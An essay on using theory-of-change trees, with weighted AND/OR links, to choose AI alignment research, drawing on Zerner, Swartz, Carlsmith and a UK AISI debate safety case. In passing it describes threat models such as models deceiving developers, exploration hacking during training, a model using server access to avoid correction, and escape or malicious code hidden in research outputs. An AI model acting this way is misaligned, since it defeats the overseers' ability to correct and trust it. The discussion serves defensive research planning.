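# Theory-of-change trees for deciding what to work on in AI alignment research

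## What a theory-of-change tree is and where the idea comes from

A theory of change is an explicit account of how an activity should bring about a goal. To write one, people work backwards from the goal, asking at each step what would have to happen first. Charities, aid agencies and political campaigners use these accounts to check how much their work contributes to their goals. A theory-of-change tree is such an account drawn as a branching diagram, with the ultimate aim at the top, the subgoals that would bring it about below, and the things a person could start doing now at the bottom. Each line has a weight, which is an estimate of how much the lower item helps the one above it. Adam Zerner described the idea in *Losing the root for the tree* (2022), a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and artificial intelligence. He wrote about web pages, weightlifting and a career,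 and a reader who worked on AI alignment applied the idea to research.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them, and to find ways of checking that they do, even when the systems become more capable than the people checking them. A researcher's daily work, such as building a dataset, working on a proof or fixing a bug in a training script, is far removed from the ultimate goal, which concerns how future systems will behave in situations that may arise only once. The researcher may never learn whether a year's project made any difference, and in the meantime has to rely largely on the opinions of other researchers, whom a newcomer may not know. Papers, benchmark scores and the approval of colleagues arrive much sooner than any evidence about the ultimate goal, and it is easy to start pursuing them instead.

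### The parts of a tree

The root is the ultimate aim, and it sits at the top of the page, as in a family tree. A subgoal is any aim between the root and the bottom that people pursue because it helps achieve the goal above it. A task is an item at the bottom that somebody could begin today. A link is a line joining a goal to something below it that helps achieve it, and a path is a chain of links from a task up to the root.

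Suppose a researcher writes "very capable AI systems do not cause a catastrophe" at the top, or root, of her tree. Under it she puts two subgoals, that developers can tell when a model is deceiving them and that they hold back any model they catch doing so. Under the first she puts another subgoal, a detector that reads a model's internal activity and reliably picks out deceptive answers. At the bottom, under the detector, she puts a task for this week, which is to collect a few hundred cases in which a model gives a false answer to a question it answers correctly in other settings. The path from this task to the root goes through the detector and then the developers' ability to notice deception.

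Every link in this small tree is a claim that somebody could dispute. A colleague might agree that the cases would improve the detector but doubt that a better detector would help much, because he expects developers to release a profitable model whatever the detector shows. He disputes the second subgoal, so more work on the dataset would not address his objection. Without the drawing, this disagreement could easily turn into a long argument about whether deception detection is "important". The link weights add more detail by recording how much the upper item improves for a small improvement in the lower one.

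### Working backwards

Evaluators of social programmes began using theories of change because they faced a problem much like the alignment researcher's. In the early 1990s, American foundations were funding programmes that tried to improve a poor neighbourhood's schools, jobs, housing and health services all at once. It was very hard to tell whether these programmes worked, because results took years and there was no identical neighbourhood to compare against. Carol Weiss, an evaluation scholar at Harvard, argued in 1995 that this was partly because the designers had seldom written down how they expected their activities to lead to the results. If they did, evaluators could check the early steps without waiting for the final results.

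The Aspen Institute Roundtable on Community Change, which worked on such schemes, turned this into a procedure called backward mapping. A group starts with the long-term outcome, asks which conditions must hold for it to happen, asks the same question of each condition in turn, and chooses its activities last. Backward mapping was from the start a group exercise in which people discussed their disagreements openly. The Roundtable's practical guide, Andrea Anderson's *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change*, includes step-by-step instructions for the person who runs the meeting.

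The distinction most LessWrong readers would have known, between a theory of change and what he calls a theory of action, comes from *Theory of Change* (2010), a talk by the American programmer and political activist Aaron Swartz. Someone with a theory of action works forwards from what they already know how to do. If they want a smaller defence budget and have a blog, they write a blog post about the defence budget; an academic with the same wish publishes papers. Someone with a theory of change starts from the goal and keeps asking, "Concretely, how does one achieve that?"

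Swartz took his audience through the questions. The budget shrinks if Congress passes a smaller one, which takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature. Politicians vote for something because they think it is right, because it will help them win the next election, or because their peers press them to. A stranger who tells a congressional leader that a cut would serve the leader's own beliefs will get a smile and a nod, because the leader has no reason to trust the stranger. So the campaigner has to find people the politicians trust and work out what would persuade those people. A blog post may still be one of the steps, but it would be written for a particular reader and purpose. Swartz conceded that this takes a long time and may not be worth the trouble for a single blog post. He was criticising organisations in Washington that spent millions of dollars a year and had hardly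 begun to ask these questions.

Swartz told the audience that he had planned a book in the same way, asking what makes a bestseller and working back to things he could do. In a comment on the essay, Seth Finkelstein objected that the chain need not end in something a person can do. It may end in a step that nobody knows how to take, or one that will very probably fail. This worry is more serious for alignment than for Swartz's examples. Congress has cut defence budgets before, and some books become bestsellers every year, but nobody has yet aligned a system far more capable than its makers. A researcher who works backwards from that aim meets an unsolved problem within a few steps. I think the method still helps, even if it only shows where the unsolved problem is, but it doesn't guarantee finding a task that leads all the way to the goal.

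The rationalist community, a loose group centered on LessWrong, already had a related exercise called goal factoring, which the Center for Applied Rationality taught at its workshops. A person takes something they already do, lists the goals it serves, and looks for a cheaper or more pleasant way to serve each one. Someone who goes to a gym for fitness and company might do better with a bicycle and a weekly dinner with friends. Backward mapping differs in that it starts from an aim and identifies an activity only at the end.

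Theories of change are still controversial, and not everyone who recommends them uses them. In *Nailing the basics* (2023), a staff member at Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to found charities, complained that far fewer effective altruism organisations wrote one than an outsider would expect. Charity Entrepreneurship taught the method to its trainees but had no theory of change on its own website until the day this piece was published. The practice is common in international development, where *Countering Misunderstanding and Misuses of Theories of Change* (2026) reports that more and more people are questioning its value even as its use grows. The paper defends the method and attributes the disappointments to misunderstanding, misuse and a lack of imagination.

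### Zerner's product manager

Zerner's post is a story in five short parts, with small diagrams. It opens with a man who wants to be healthy. To be healthy he needs exercise, for exercise he needs strength, and for strength he needs protein. He then has to learn about the timing, source and quality of protein, and he can't trust the supplement companies on these questions, so he listens to podcasts and compares brands. Each step follows sensibly from the one before, but by the end he is an amateur expert on protein powder and has stopped asking about his health.

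The same thing then happens to him at work. He is a product manager at Danslist, an invented rival to Craigslist, and he manages the page that lists products for sale. He wants the page to be good, so he wants it to be fast. The engineers suggest fetching its data from three services at the same time instead of one after another. The second service needs the first one's response and the third needs the second's, so the team would have to rewrite all three. The rewrite needs features that the current database lacks, so he announces a migration to a new one, and the team starts writing tickets.

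Only then does he ask how much time the parallel fetching would save. The answer is 60 to 80 milliseconds per page load, for months of work. Meanwhile the page is loading some large code libraries of which it uses only a few functions. Removing them would save 1,200 milliseconds and take about a week. If "months" means three months, or 13 weeks, the comparison comes out like this:

| Task | Saving per page load | Work | Saving per week of work |
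|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the data in parallel | 60–80 ms | 13 weeks | 4.6–6.2 ms |
| Remove the unneeded libraries | 1,200 ms | 1 week | 1,200 ms |

A week spent on the libraries adds roughly 195 to 260 times as much speed as a week spent on the migration. The three months are an assumption, but the libraries would still add more speed per week unless the team could finish the migration, the rewrite and the parallel fetching in under three working hours.

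Zerner shows the mistake through the thickness of the tree's lines. The lines beneath "parallelize" are thick, because the parallel fetching can't happen without the rewrite, and the rewrite can't happen without the new database. The line from "parallelize" up to "speed" is thin, so everything below it can do only a little for the page, however necessary each piece is to the one above. The migration looked reasonable to people who saw only that lower part of the tree. The line above "speed" is thin as well. Functionality matters most to the listings page, with usability fairly close behind, speed third and aesthetics a distant fourth. Removing the libraries is therefore a very good way to improve speed, but speed matters only moderately, so the manager looks for work on the other branches.

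Three years later he wants to be a vice-president and makes the opposite move, which Zerner calls "bubbling up". He asks what his current goal is for, rather than looking for better tasks under it. The listings page is one of several pages that, along with things like customer support, make up the users' experience, and that experience is one of the things that contribute to the company's success. He then considers what buyers and sellers want. A buyer would rather save $5 on a hair dryer than use a better-looking website, and a seller will go wherever the price is $5 higher. He concludes that the company most needs plenty of people trading on it. He learns that users would refer their friends for a modest payment, far less than a new customer is worth, so he takes a plan for paid referrals to the senior managers. They adopt it, it succeeds, and he gets his promotion. Ten years later he is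 chief executive of another company.

He is also miserable, so he bubbles up again. He pursued his career for the sake of happiness, but he had enough money for that as a product manager, and his job now leaves him little time for his wife and children. He lifted weights four times a week for the sake of health, but he has neglected cardio, he sleeps badly and his blood pressure is poor. He resigns, cuts the lifting to once every two weeks, and lives happily with his family until a nuclear weapon kills them all. Zerner remarks that being alive is a crucial component of happiness, and closes by asking whether anything could have been done if the man had identified that component earlier.

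The ending shows a different kind of error. Every earlier error in the story was one of weight, which the man could have corrected by looking harder at the lines already on the page. Survival was not on the page, so no amount of care over the thickness of the other lines would have brought it to his notice.

The story makes the method look a little better than it is. A web team can measure page loads in milliseconds, and Zerner, who invented Danslist, could decide what the measurements were. An alignment researcher choosing between a dataset and a theoretical paper has no comparable measurement.

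### The "treeory of change"

An alignment researcher connected the idea to his field in the comments on Zerner's post, which doesn't mention alignment research. He wrote that he "would genuinely not be surprised" if the frame proved a key cause of his becoming far more productive, and proposed calling the trees "treeory of change". The commenter was very probably Adam Shimi, who at the time ran Refine, an incubator for new alignment researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture. Two months later Shimi used the same term in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), which also links to Zerner's post. There he listed building a treeory of change among the exercises he had come to think necessary at the start of such a programme for participants who would develop their own research directions.

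By then Shimi had done some bubbling up himself, and he questioned whether Refine's goal of creating new researchers with new agendas was the right one. He had grown suspicious of goals so far removed from the problem, because training other people to find out what alignment requires delays the work of finding out. He thought such training might still be the best choice if there were more time, or for somebody without their own plan of attack, but he had a plan and was neglecting it.

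This is weak evidence that the trees work, since it consists of an enthusiastic reader's forecast about himself and a later recommendation, apparently from the same man. Another reader, who had drawn some trees and liked them, found that they led each time to what felt like common sense, and guessed that half the people who tried the technique might notice no improvement. Zerner claimed less for the trees than his admirers did. When asked whether he wanted people to calculate everything from an ultimate goal of happiness and long life, he answered that the post took no position on what the ultimate goal should be, or on whether calculation or rules of thumb served it better. His point was that people who lose sight of their goal pursue it badly.

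One reader asked Zerner what the thickness of a line stands for and how to use it to compare two tasks at the ends of different paths. Without an answer, the reader said, the tree was hardly more use than a reminder to think about the big picture. The question is fair, because Zerner draws one line thick because the lower item is indispensable and another thin because the gain is small. Another commenter suggested a more exact reading, in which the weights measure what a little more of something would add at present and take into account how hard the work is as well as how much it matters. This commenter also said that the structure is not really a tree, because something like mental health affects happiness both directly and through almost everything else a person does.

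## Choosing the root and drawing the subgoals

Somebody has to draw the lines of a tree before people can argue about their weight. Zerner's story doesn't help much with drawing them, because its hero tends to discover a branch only after years on another one. The procedure below is based mainly on backward mapping. It also borrows some checks from safety engineering, where companies have to explain, often with a diagram, why a system is safe enough to use.

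### Drawing the tree

A researcher starts with the root, worded so that people could agree afterwards on whether it came true. "AI goes well" is too vague, because two people could live through the same decade and disagree about whether it had. "Before 2050, no AI system acting against its developers' intentions kills a million people or takes power permanently from human governments" is much better. The date and the number are arbitrary, and the wording leaves out things she may care about, such as criminals using an obedient AI to make weapons, but she can list those beside the root. She may not learn for decades whether the root came true, but the exact wording helps much sooner, whenever she decides whether a proposed subgoal would contribute to it.

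The next step is to ask what would concretely bring the root about, write down the answers, and ask the same question about each answer. An answer should describe something that might or might not happen. For example, "an auditor can tell from a model's internal activity that it is lying" is a subgoal, since one could find out whether any auditor can, while "interpretability", the study of what goes on inside a model, is only a topic. A tree made of topics doesn't show why anything lower down should help anything higher up, but topics are tempting because researchers organise their conferences and job titles around them.

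The questioning stops at tasks that a person could start this week, such as "collect a few hundred false answers from a model that knows the right ones" rather than "develop a reliable lie detector". Some branches won't reach such a task, as Finkelstein warned, and it is best to leave the gap visible. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer might one day argue that an AI system is safe. Where they had no evidence for a step, they drew an empty evidence box. An empty box is more useful than a vague task because other people can see where ideas are welcome.

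The researcher puts her current project on a separate sheet. She works upwards from it, asking who would use the result if the project succeeded and what they would do differently, and then checks whether this drawing connects to the tree. If she puts the project into the tree from the start, she will probably distort a subgoal or two to fit it. A project that doesn't connect may be a poor one, or the tree may lack a branch. She may also have started it out of curiosity, which can be a good reason.

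The next step is to mark each goal as AND or OR. An AND goal needs every item below it, and an OR goal needs only one. In the researcher's small tree, the root was an AND goal, because catching a deceptive model does no good if the company releases it anyway. The detector could be an OR goal, since it could work either by examining the model's internal activity or by cross-questioning the model.

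The way to check an AND goal is to imagine that everything below it has happened and ask whether the goal could still fail. If it could, something is missing. Buhl and colleagues follow a notation that requires anyone who splits a claim into parts to add a claim explaining why the parts are enough, unless they logically imply the whole. Zerner's chief executive might have thought of survival if somebody had asked him whether exercise, sleep and a happy family would be enough. AND goals are also less likely to be met than they look. If four subgoals each have an independent 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is only 66%.

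It helps to check whether the alternatives under an OR goal would fail together. Three independent methods that each work half the time will all fail in one case out of eight. If all three work only when the same assumption holds, and it holds half the time, they will all fail in at least half of cases. Many goals are neither AND nor OR, because several things each make success more likely but none is necessary or sufficient. It is better to leave such a goal unmarked than to label it AND or OR. The marks will also affect the weights, since progress on one subgoal of an AND goal may be worth nothing while another is missing.

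Finally, the researcher writes on each link who has to act and what has to be true for the lower item to help the upper one. On the link from the detector to developers noticing deception, she might write that a safety team has to run the detector on every new model before release, and that the detector has to keep working on models more capable than the ones she built it for. Buhl and colleagues use red ovals to mark what they call defeaters, which are possible facts that would undo a step in the argument if true. Writing down such facts can show the researcher that she had taken someone's cooperation for granted.

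### What to put at the top

Two careful people can follow all of these steps and draw trees that hardly overlap if they start from different roots. For example, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of not failing in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). In "victory", people keep control of their AI systems and get the main benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In "costly non-failure", they keep control but give up some of those benefits.

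If the root is only to prevent a catastrophe, a lasting international ban on the most capable systems would satisfy it, so the tree needs branches for diplomacy and for checking that nobody cheats. If the root is a good long-term future, a ban is at most a step toward it, and the tree also needs branches for sharing the benefits of AI, for stopping governments from using obedient AI against their citizens, and perhaps for the treatment of AI systems that might have feelings. These may all be worth working on, but the drawback of such a broad root is that almost any decent activity connects to it somehow.

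Buhl and colleagues chose a much narrower root, safe deployment by a single company. They imagined an AI company using a slightly superhuman system for its own research. One copy answers the staff's questions but can't run code. Another does research in a datacentre that has no outside connection and is reset by the company after each job. A tree with this root doesn't need branches about other companies and governments, but it does need new ones about whether the staff really reset the datacentre and what could leave it along with the research papers.

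People inside the company could check many of these things, which is an advantage. But the company could reach its root and a competitor could still cause the catastrophe a month later. The fix is to move up a level in the tree and ask what the deployment is for. Buhl and colleagues answer that early systems under careful conditions might do alignment research that prevents a catastrophe from later, more dangerous systems. Drawing that answer as a link in the tree lets other people dispute it.

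One of Carlsmith's readers suggested another candidate for the root, an "endgame", which is a state where AI poses almost no threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects, either permanently or for as long as people need to decide carefully what to do next. This root would suit someone who wants more than survival but can't say what a good future contains, because it leaves that question to people with more time. The reader added that the same state may be an endgame in one strategy and an intermediate step in another.

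Preventing a catastrophe from misaligned AI is a sensible compromise for the root of a tree used to choose alignment research. It rules out most of what a person could do with her life but is still broad enough to cover other companies' behaviour.

### Blocking the routes to disaster

When the root goal is to prevent something, the subgoals can instead come from a story about how it would happen. Some alignment researchers ask why they expect AI to go badly, write the answer as a specific story, and look for the step that is easiest to prevent. For example, suppose a company trains a model to finish long projects, and the training rewards it for pursuing goals persistently. The model learns goals that differ somewhat from the intended ones, and the company's tests miss the difference. The company then gives the model access to its servers, and the model uses that access to avoid correction.

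If every step in the story is necessary, breaking any one of them prevents this particular disaster. The researcher can ask why each step would happen and whether more work could stop it. She won't do much to change the company's wish for a model that finishes long projects, because there is too much money behind it. She would do better to study whether training has to produce persistent goals and whether tests could reveal them.

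The AND and OR marks swap places between the two methods. Several plans for success might work and only one has to (OR), but every step in that plan has to succeed (AND). Disaster scenarios all have to be prevented (AND), but blocking any one step is enough to prevent a scenario (OR).

People find it easier to be specific about a disaster they expect than about a success they can barely picture. A disaster story also offers several places to intervene, whereas someone working back from success may settle on the first plan that comes to mind. How much this method helps depends on what would happen by default. If AI would probably turn out fine apart from a few known dangers, blocking those dangers removes much of the risk. Someone who expects disaster unless there is a strong positive reason for safety gains little from blocking one story, because many others remain. The story may also be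 wrong about where the danger lies, so the step she blocks may not matter.

The two methods work well together. Buhl and colleagues put a positive claim at the top, that the system will not cause unacceptable outcomes, and disasters lower down. The research copy can affect the outside world only by escaping or through what leaves the datacentre, which is either a research paper or something hidden alongside it. They therefore list false research, malicious code and escape as threats, and separately claim that the list is complete. They would support that claim by asking experts to look for other ways the system could do harm.

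### Other people's trees

Alignment research can be sorted by its history or by how theoretical it is. *AI Risk Intro 2*, an introduction for newcomers, recommends dividing it in a way that explains why researchers believe their work will help. A theory-of-change tree does this, and several published breakdowns are close to being one.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an early breakdown in a talk called *Current Work in AI Alignment*, and posted its overview slide as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). The root is making AI go well. Below it are making AI systems try to do what people want (alignment), making them competent enough to succeed, and coping with AI's impacts on the world. Building an aligned system takes extra money or effort, which people in the field call the alignment tax. Christiano divided alignment into getting developers to pay this tax and reducing it.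 Further down are subgoals such as inferring human preferences and verifying the properties of advanced systems.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on the post that the tax applies only to alignment, not to competence. The talk, which predates ChatGPT, is mainly about alignment, so Christiano said much less about coping with AI's impacts. His distinction between lowering the tax and paying it has lasted better than many of the details. Preventing harm requires both an alignment method and a developer willing to use it, however low the method's tax.

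Carlsmith puts victory or costly non-failure at the top, then separates what people can change from what they can't. He calls the technical facts that decide how hard alignment is the "problem profile". One such fact is whether ordinary training tends to produce models that scheme against their developers. The "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which civilisation would avoid failure. The overall chance of avoiding failure is the chance of facing each problem profile times the chance of coping with it, summed over all possible profiles. People can influence only the chance of coping, so Carlsmith warns against insisting on safety whatever the problem profile. For example, a group that accepts only provable safety may neglect more ordinary methods that are easier to improve.

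He divides competence into safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint, and compares them to equipment for exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a torch that reveals it, and capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until the way is clear. The explorers need all three unless they are lucky, so competence is close to an AND goal. A catch-all category, backdrop capacity, covers things that affect the other three, such as education, wealth and trustworthy institutions.

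This tree stops well above the level of individual tasks. Its lowest items are "waystations", milestones such as a global pause in AI development, AI systems that do alignment research, or working copies of human brains on computers. Carlsmith says a good waystation generally makes it clear why the path becomes much easier from there. People can apply the same test to any subgoal near the top of a tree, and many subgoals will fail it.

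Reaching concrete tasks usually requires narrowing the root. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, described a way to do this in its May 2025 research agenda. The team sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and looks for gaps in it. It then tries to turn the gaps into well-defined problems for specialists who don't yet work on alignment, such as complexity theorists. The team takes this approach because it thinks alignment problems depend on one another in ways that are hard to see. Without a map of these dependencies, it argues, researchers choose problems that are elegant or easy to test and neglect others, however important they are to the whole.

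The debate sketch by Buhl and colleagues is the team's main example. Debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue over an answer, a judge picks the winner and the winner gets a reward. The argument that the research system is safe depends on four claims, and all of them have to hold:

- Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
- A system that plays the game well makes few mistakes.
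- The mistakes stay rare once the company starts using the system.
- Rare mistakes can't do unacceptable harm in this setting.

The path under the claim about training leads down to a specific experiment. The system might fail to learn the game because of exploration hacking, in which it avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. To rule this out, a developer needs evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards. One suggestion is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. A researcher with two small models could start this experiment within a week and could also explain how the result would bear on the safety of the whole system.

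Buhl and colleagues say it is mostly a hunch that exploration hacking is the main obstacle at this point. They develop only one of their three threats, and they don't think anyone could make a strong argument from the sketch with current techniques. The sketch also covers only settings where a few mistakes are tolerable, which probably excludes the most dangerous systems. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the team's plan, Jacob Pfau hopes that the same research problems would come up if another method replaced debate. One reader didn't expect debate to work but agreed that many of the agenda's research problems were useful anyway. A task that appears in several people's trees is a safer choice than one that depends on a single plan.

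The size of a branch is a poor guide to its value. In the agenda for its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, UK AISI warns that some areas have more detail than others largely because its own teams and collaborators have worked on them. The same will be true of anyone's tree, since people draw the part they know best in the most detail.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) starts from research agendas rather than a root goal. It organises about 800 links by agenda and gives many agendas a short theory of change, but it doesn't connect the agendas in a single tree. Its theory of change for unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, is that developers can erase what a model has learned about virology or its own safety controls more cheaply than they can retrain it.

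The entry for iterative alignment, the repeated adjustment of models that most AI companies rely on, is mostly a list of assumptions. They include that today's kind of model might scale up to human-level AI, that progress will be generally smooth, and that a model can't easily deceive people at the first attempt. Arb Research wrote the list on behalf of a large and varied group, not all of whom would accept every item, but it is a good example of what to write on a link.

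Other entries would change the shape of the tree. According to Shallow Review's *Aligning to context*, one small group believes that many classic alignment problems come from a basic mistake about what human values are, and that correcting that mistake would unblock four of them at once. On that view, research that treats the four as separate branches misses their common cause.

The review leaves out policy, misuse and most work on restraining AI development. Its compilers also say it mostly captures work that is already easy to describe, on problems that are easy to describe. A newcomer can use it to fill in tasks at the bottom of a tree but has to find the upper part elsewhere.

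### Whether alignment comes apart at all

All of these breakdowns assume that people can work on parts of alignment separately. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Stuart Armstrong (2026) thinks alignment probably can't be divided into smaller, simpler parts. He sees the central difficulty as getting an AI to extend human values sensibly to situations nobody had in mind, and he thinks most alignment failures are failures to do this.

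The seemingly modest subgoal of getting an AI to let people switch it off turns into the larger alignment problem. A system could leave its off switch alone and still do something irreversible before anyone reached the switch, or hand its work to another system that has no switch. To rule this out, the system needs some understanding of why people want the switch and what else they would object to.

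*Different views of alignment have different consequences* describes a related worry about partial solutions. On what it calls the conventional view, a statement of human values that lacks some key elements is not much safer when combined with a box that confines the AI to text conversations, because an AI clever enough to get around each one could probably get around both together. If so, an OR goal near the top of the tree offers much less protection than it seems to, and a half-finished branch may be worth almost nothing.

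UK AISI says it aims to break down the problems within alignment and then direct money and effort to the resulting subproblems. Its alignment team says that most of the questions from its debate sketch don't depend on progress with the others, and that a newcomer can understand them without the full picture. The team thinks there are already enough problems for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment. UK AISI's Alignment Project page on what AI systems choose to reveal is structured like a short path through the tree. It first explains why the subject matters for honesty and for supervising other models, then turns to specific questions.

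The reader who liked the team's problems also raised a worry close to Armstrong's. One goal of the agenda is to find debate methods that withstand systematic human error, but in a detailed enough account of human beings, every error might be systematic. The problem could then grow as large as alignment itself. The answer he got was to assume only that human judges are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of questions, and to design the debate to detect when errors on that fraction could reverse the result. In those cases the method reports uncertainty. This is still a big assumption about people, as the respondent conceded, but it lets a theorist start work without a general account of human error.

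Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the Institute (2026) are more cautious about putting the pieces back together. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they examine plans for AI systems to take over alignment research, including the idea of dividing a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the smaller judgements remain hard, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next real model. The smaller judgements may also share the same error. Ten papers might each suggest that a model is safe while all relying on one theory of how models behave, and counting them as ten independent reasons would make someone far too confident. The researchers conclude that dividing a judgement helps as long as people can judge each piece more accurately than the whole, but they say it is an open question how often this is true in alignment.

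Armstrong himself divides his plan into three components. The AI has to recognise that its values don't clearly cover a new situation, work out which features of the situation should count, and then reach a good decision and improve it with outside criticism. This is consistent with his objection because the components are stages of a single ability, though different people could still work on them. His objection is strongest against assuming that a finished set of pieces must add up to alignment, and much weaker against dividing up the work. He accepts that he may be wrong to treat all these problems as one, and proposes to test this by seeing whether his framework succeeds or "falls apart into disparate disconnected problems".

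His theory of change includes two things that many others leave out. The first is what the world would gain if the project failed, which is that one promising approach would be ruled out and the problem would be better understood. The second is that success would increase AI capabilities, which he regards as a danger. A tree should include the harm a task might do as well as the good.

### A tree with three branches

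The researcher who was collecting false answers can now redraw her tree. Her root, in the exact wording given earlier, is to avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Her first drawing dealt only with catching deceptive models. Carlsmith's safety progress and Christiano's alignment tax suggest considering two other subgoals, so her new tree has three: (A) detecting dangerous models, (B) developing training methods that produce fewer of them, and (C) getting developers to adopt methods that already work. She gives each subgoal one task to keep the drawing small.

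| Subgoal | Task | Who has to act | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Detecting dangerous models | Collect a few hundred cases in which a model gives a false answer to a question it answers correctly elsewhere | Safety teams run the resulting detector, and managers hold back the models it flags | The detector works on models more capable than the ones used to build it |
| B. Training methods that produce fewer dangerous models | Retrain a small model with a changed reward and measure how often it cheats on programming tests | Training teams use the new method | Less cheating in a small model means less dangerous behaviour in a large one |
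| C. Adoption of known methods by developers | Write working code and a short guide for a published safety test, and offer them to a developer that doesn't run it | The developer's engineers install the test, and its managers accept the delay | The test is worth running, and the developer skips it because of the effort involved |

Progress on any of the three subgoals makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely, so the root is neither an AND goal nor an OR goal. A perfect training method would make detection unnecessary if everyone used it, and perfect detection would be enough if developers always acted on it, but nobody expects either to be perfect.

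The branches also overlap. A new detector or training method prevents nothing until developers adopt it, so adoption arguably belongs under A and B as well. The researcher keeps C for methods that already exist and writes the adoption of new ones on the links from A and B, where it appears in the table under who has to act. Somebody else could reasonably draw the tree differently, as long as they didn't count the same benefit twice.

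Her tree has no branch for capability restraint, although Carlsmith treats it as one of his three main factors. A pause in development might well do more to achieve her root goal than anything in the table. She has left it out because she knows of no task on it that she could start this week. She writes "restraint" beside the root with an empty box under it.

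## Weighting the links by marginal effect

The researcher's new tree has three branches with a task on each, but its links have no weights. Zerner drew thicker lines on his web page where he felt strongly, and a reader asked what the thickness stood for. The researcher needs a definition of weight that answers this question. Another commenter interpreted the weight of a link more exactly, as the derivative of the upper item with respect to the lower one. This is the rate at which the upper item changes when the lower one changes very slightly and everything else stays the same.

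### Multiplying along a path

A rate needs something to count in. For each subgoal the researcher sets up a scale of 100 points, on which 0 is the present state and 100 is the best state she thinks her own work could bring about in two years. She measures the root in units, each of which is the same small increase in the probability that the root comes true. She doesn't have to say how small, because she is only comparing tasks that lead to the same root. Then she asks what one point on each subgoal would add at the top, and writes down her guesses:

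| Subgoal | Gain at the root per point of progress |
|---|---|
| A. Detecting dangerous models | 0.02 units |
| B. Training methods that produce fewer dangerous models | 0.05 units |
| C. Adoption of known methods by developers | 0.01 units |

She gives B the most weight because nobody has to catch a model that never became dangerous. A point on A is worth less to her because somebody has to act on every warning. A point on C is worth even less because she thinks the existing tests find only fairly crude failures. Another researcher could reasonably rank the three differently.

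The weights start to pay off one level down. Under A she has the detector, and she guesses that A rises by half a point for each additional percentage point of deceptive answers that the detector catches. One more percentage point is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 units at the root. In symbols, with R for the root, A for detection and D for the detector's catch rate:

∂R/∂D = ∂R/∂A × ∂A/∂D

In words, the effect of the detector on the root is the effect of detection on the root times the effect of the detector on detection. The curly d means a small change in one thing while the others stay fixed. This is the chain rule, and for a path of any length, she multiplies all the weights from bottom to top. If the lowest item is hours of work, the product is the gain at the root per hour. If an item reaches the root by several paths, she adds their products.

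The points of A cancel in the multiplication only if both weights measure A on the same scale, which is useful to check. If one person weighs the link above A on a 100-point scale and a colleague weighs the link below it on a 10-point scale, the product is wrong by a factor of ten, even though each number looks sensible by itself.

Multiplication also explains the product manager's mistake. Suppose each link beneath "parallelize" has a weight of 1, the link from there to speed has 0.05, and the link from speed to the page has 0.2. The product for the database migration is 1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. A single low-weight link anywhere on a path is enough to make the product low.

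A weight can also be negative. Armstrong fears that his project could increase AI capabilities, so his tree would need a second path from the project to the root, running through that increase, with a negative weight on one link.

### Necessary things that don't need more work

A derivative measures marginal importance, which is how much a little more of something would add given how much there already is. Absolute importance is how much people would lose if they had none of it. People often defend a project by its absolute importance when the decision about what to work on depends on its marginal importance.

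The difference is clearest under an AND goal, such as a company not releasing a deceptive model. The detector has to flag the model, which happens with probability a, and the managers then have to hold back the flagged model, which happens with probability c. The probability of stopping the model is a × c. If a is 0.6 and c is only 0.1, because the managers have a launch date to meet, the company stops 6% of its deceptive models.

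The derivative of a × c is c with respect to a, and a with respect to c. So improving detection by one percentage point stops another 0.1% of deceptive models, while making the managers one percentage point more likely to act stops another 0.6%. The researcher should leave the detector alone for now and find out what would make the managers act.

Suppose this work raises c to 0.7. The derivatives are now 0.7 for a and 0.6 for c, so improving detection now helps slightly more than improving c. The priority flipped when c passed 0.6, the value of a. Both parts were necessary throughout, so "Nothing else works without detection" was always true, but it was a poor reason to work on detection at first and a fairly good one later.

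An OR goal behaves in the opposite way. A company might detect a deceptive model either by examining its internal activity or by cross-questioning it. Say that the internal method flags a deceptive model with probability a = 0.6 and cross-questioning does so with probability b = 0.1. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one of them flags the model is:

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64

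The derivative is 1 − b = 0.9 for the internal method and 1 − a = 0.4 for cross-questioning. Improving the internal method helps when cross-questioning would have missed the model, which happens nine times in ten, while improving cross-questioning helps when the internal method would have missed it, which happens four times in ten. A percentage point of improvement therefore adds more than twice as much to the chance of catching the model if it goes to the internal method, even though that method is already the more reliable one.

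This will seem odd to anyone who prefers to diversify, and there are good reasons not to follow it blindly. It compares equal gains of one percentage point, but a point may take much less work to gain on a route that few people have tried. It also assumes that more work can raise the percentage. If the internal method misses 40% of deceptive models because they leave no readable trace, further work on it won't catch them.

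### Birnbaum's measure

Engineers had the same idea decades before Zerner's post. In the university slides *Component Importance*, Rausand credits it to the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum, who proposed in 1969 to measure a component's importance by the derivative of the system's reliability with respect to that component's reliability. A series structure needs all its components and corresponds to an AND goal, while a parallel structure needs only one and corresponds to an OR goal. By Birnbaum's measure, the component most worth improving is the weakest one in a series structure and the strongest one in a parallel structure.

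There are two ways to get the same number without calculus. One is to take the system's reliability if the component certainly worked and subtract its reliability if the component certainly failed. The other is to find the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the rest of the system is in a state where success depends on this component alone. A researcher can ask herself how likely everything else is to turn out so that her part decides the result.

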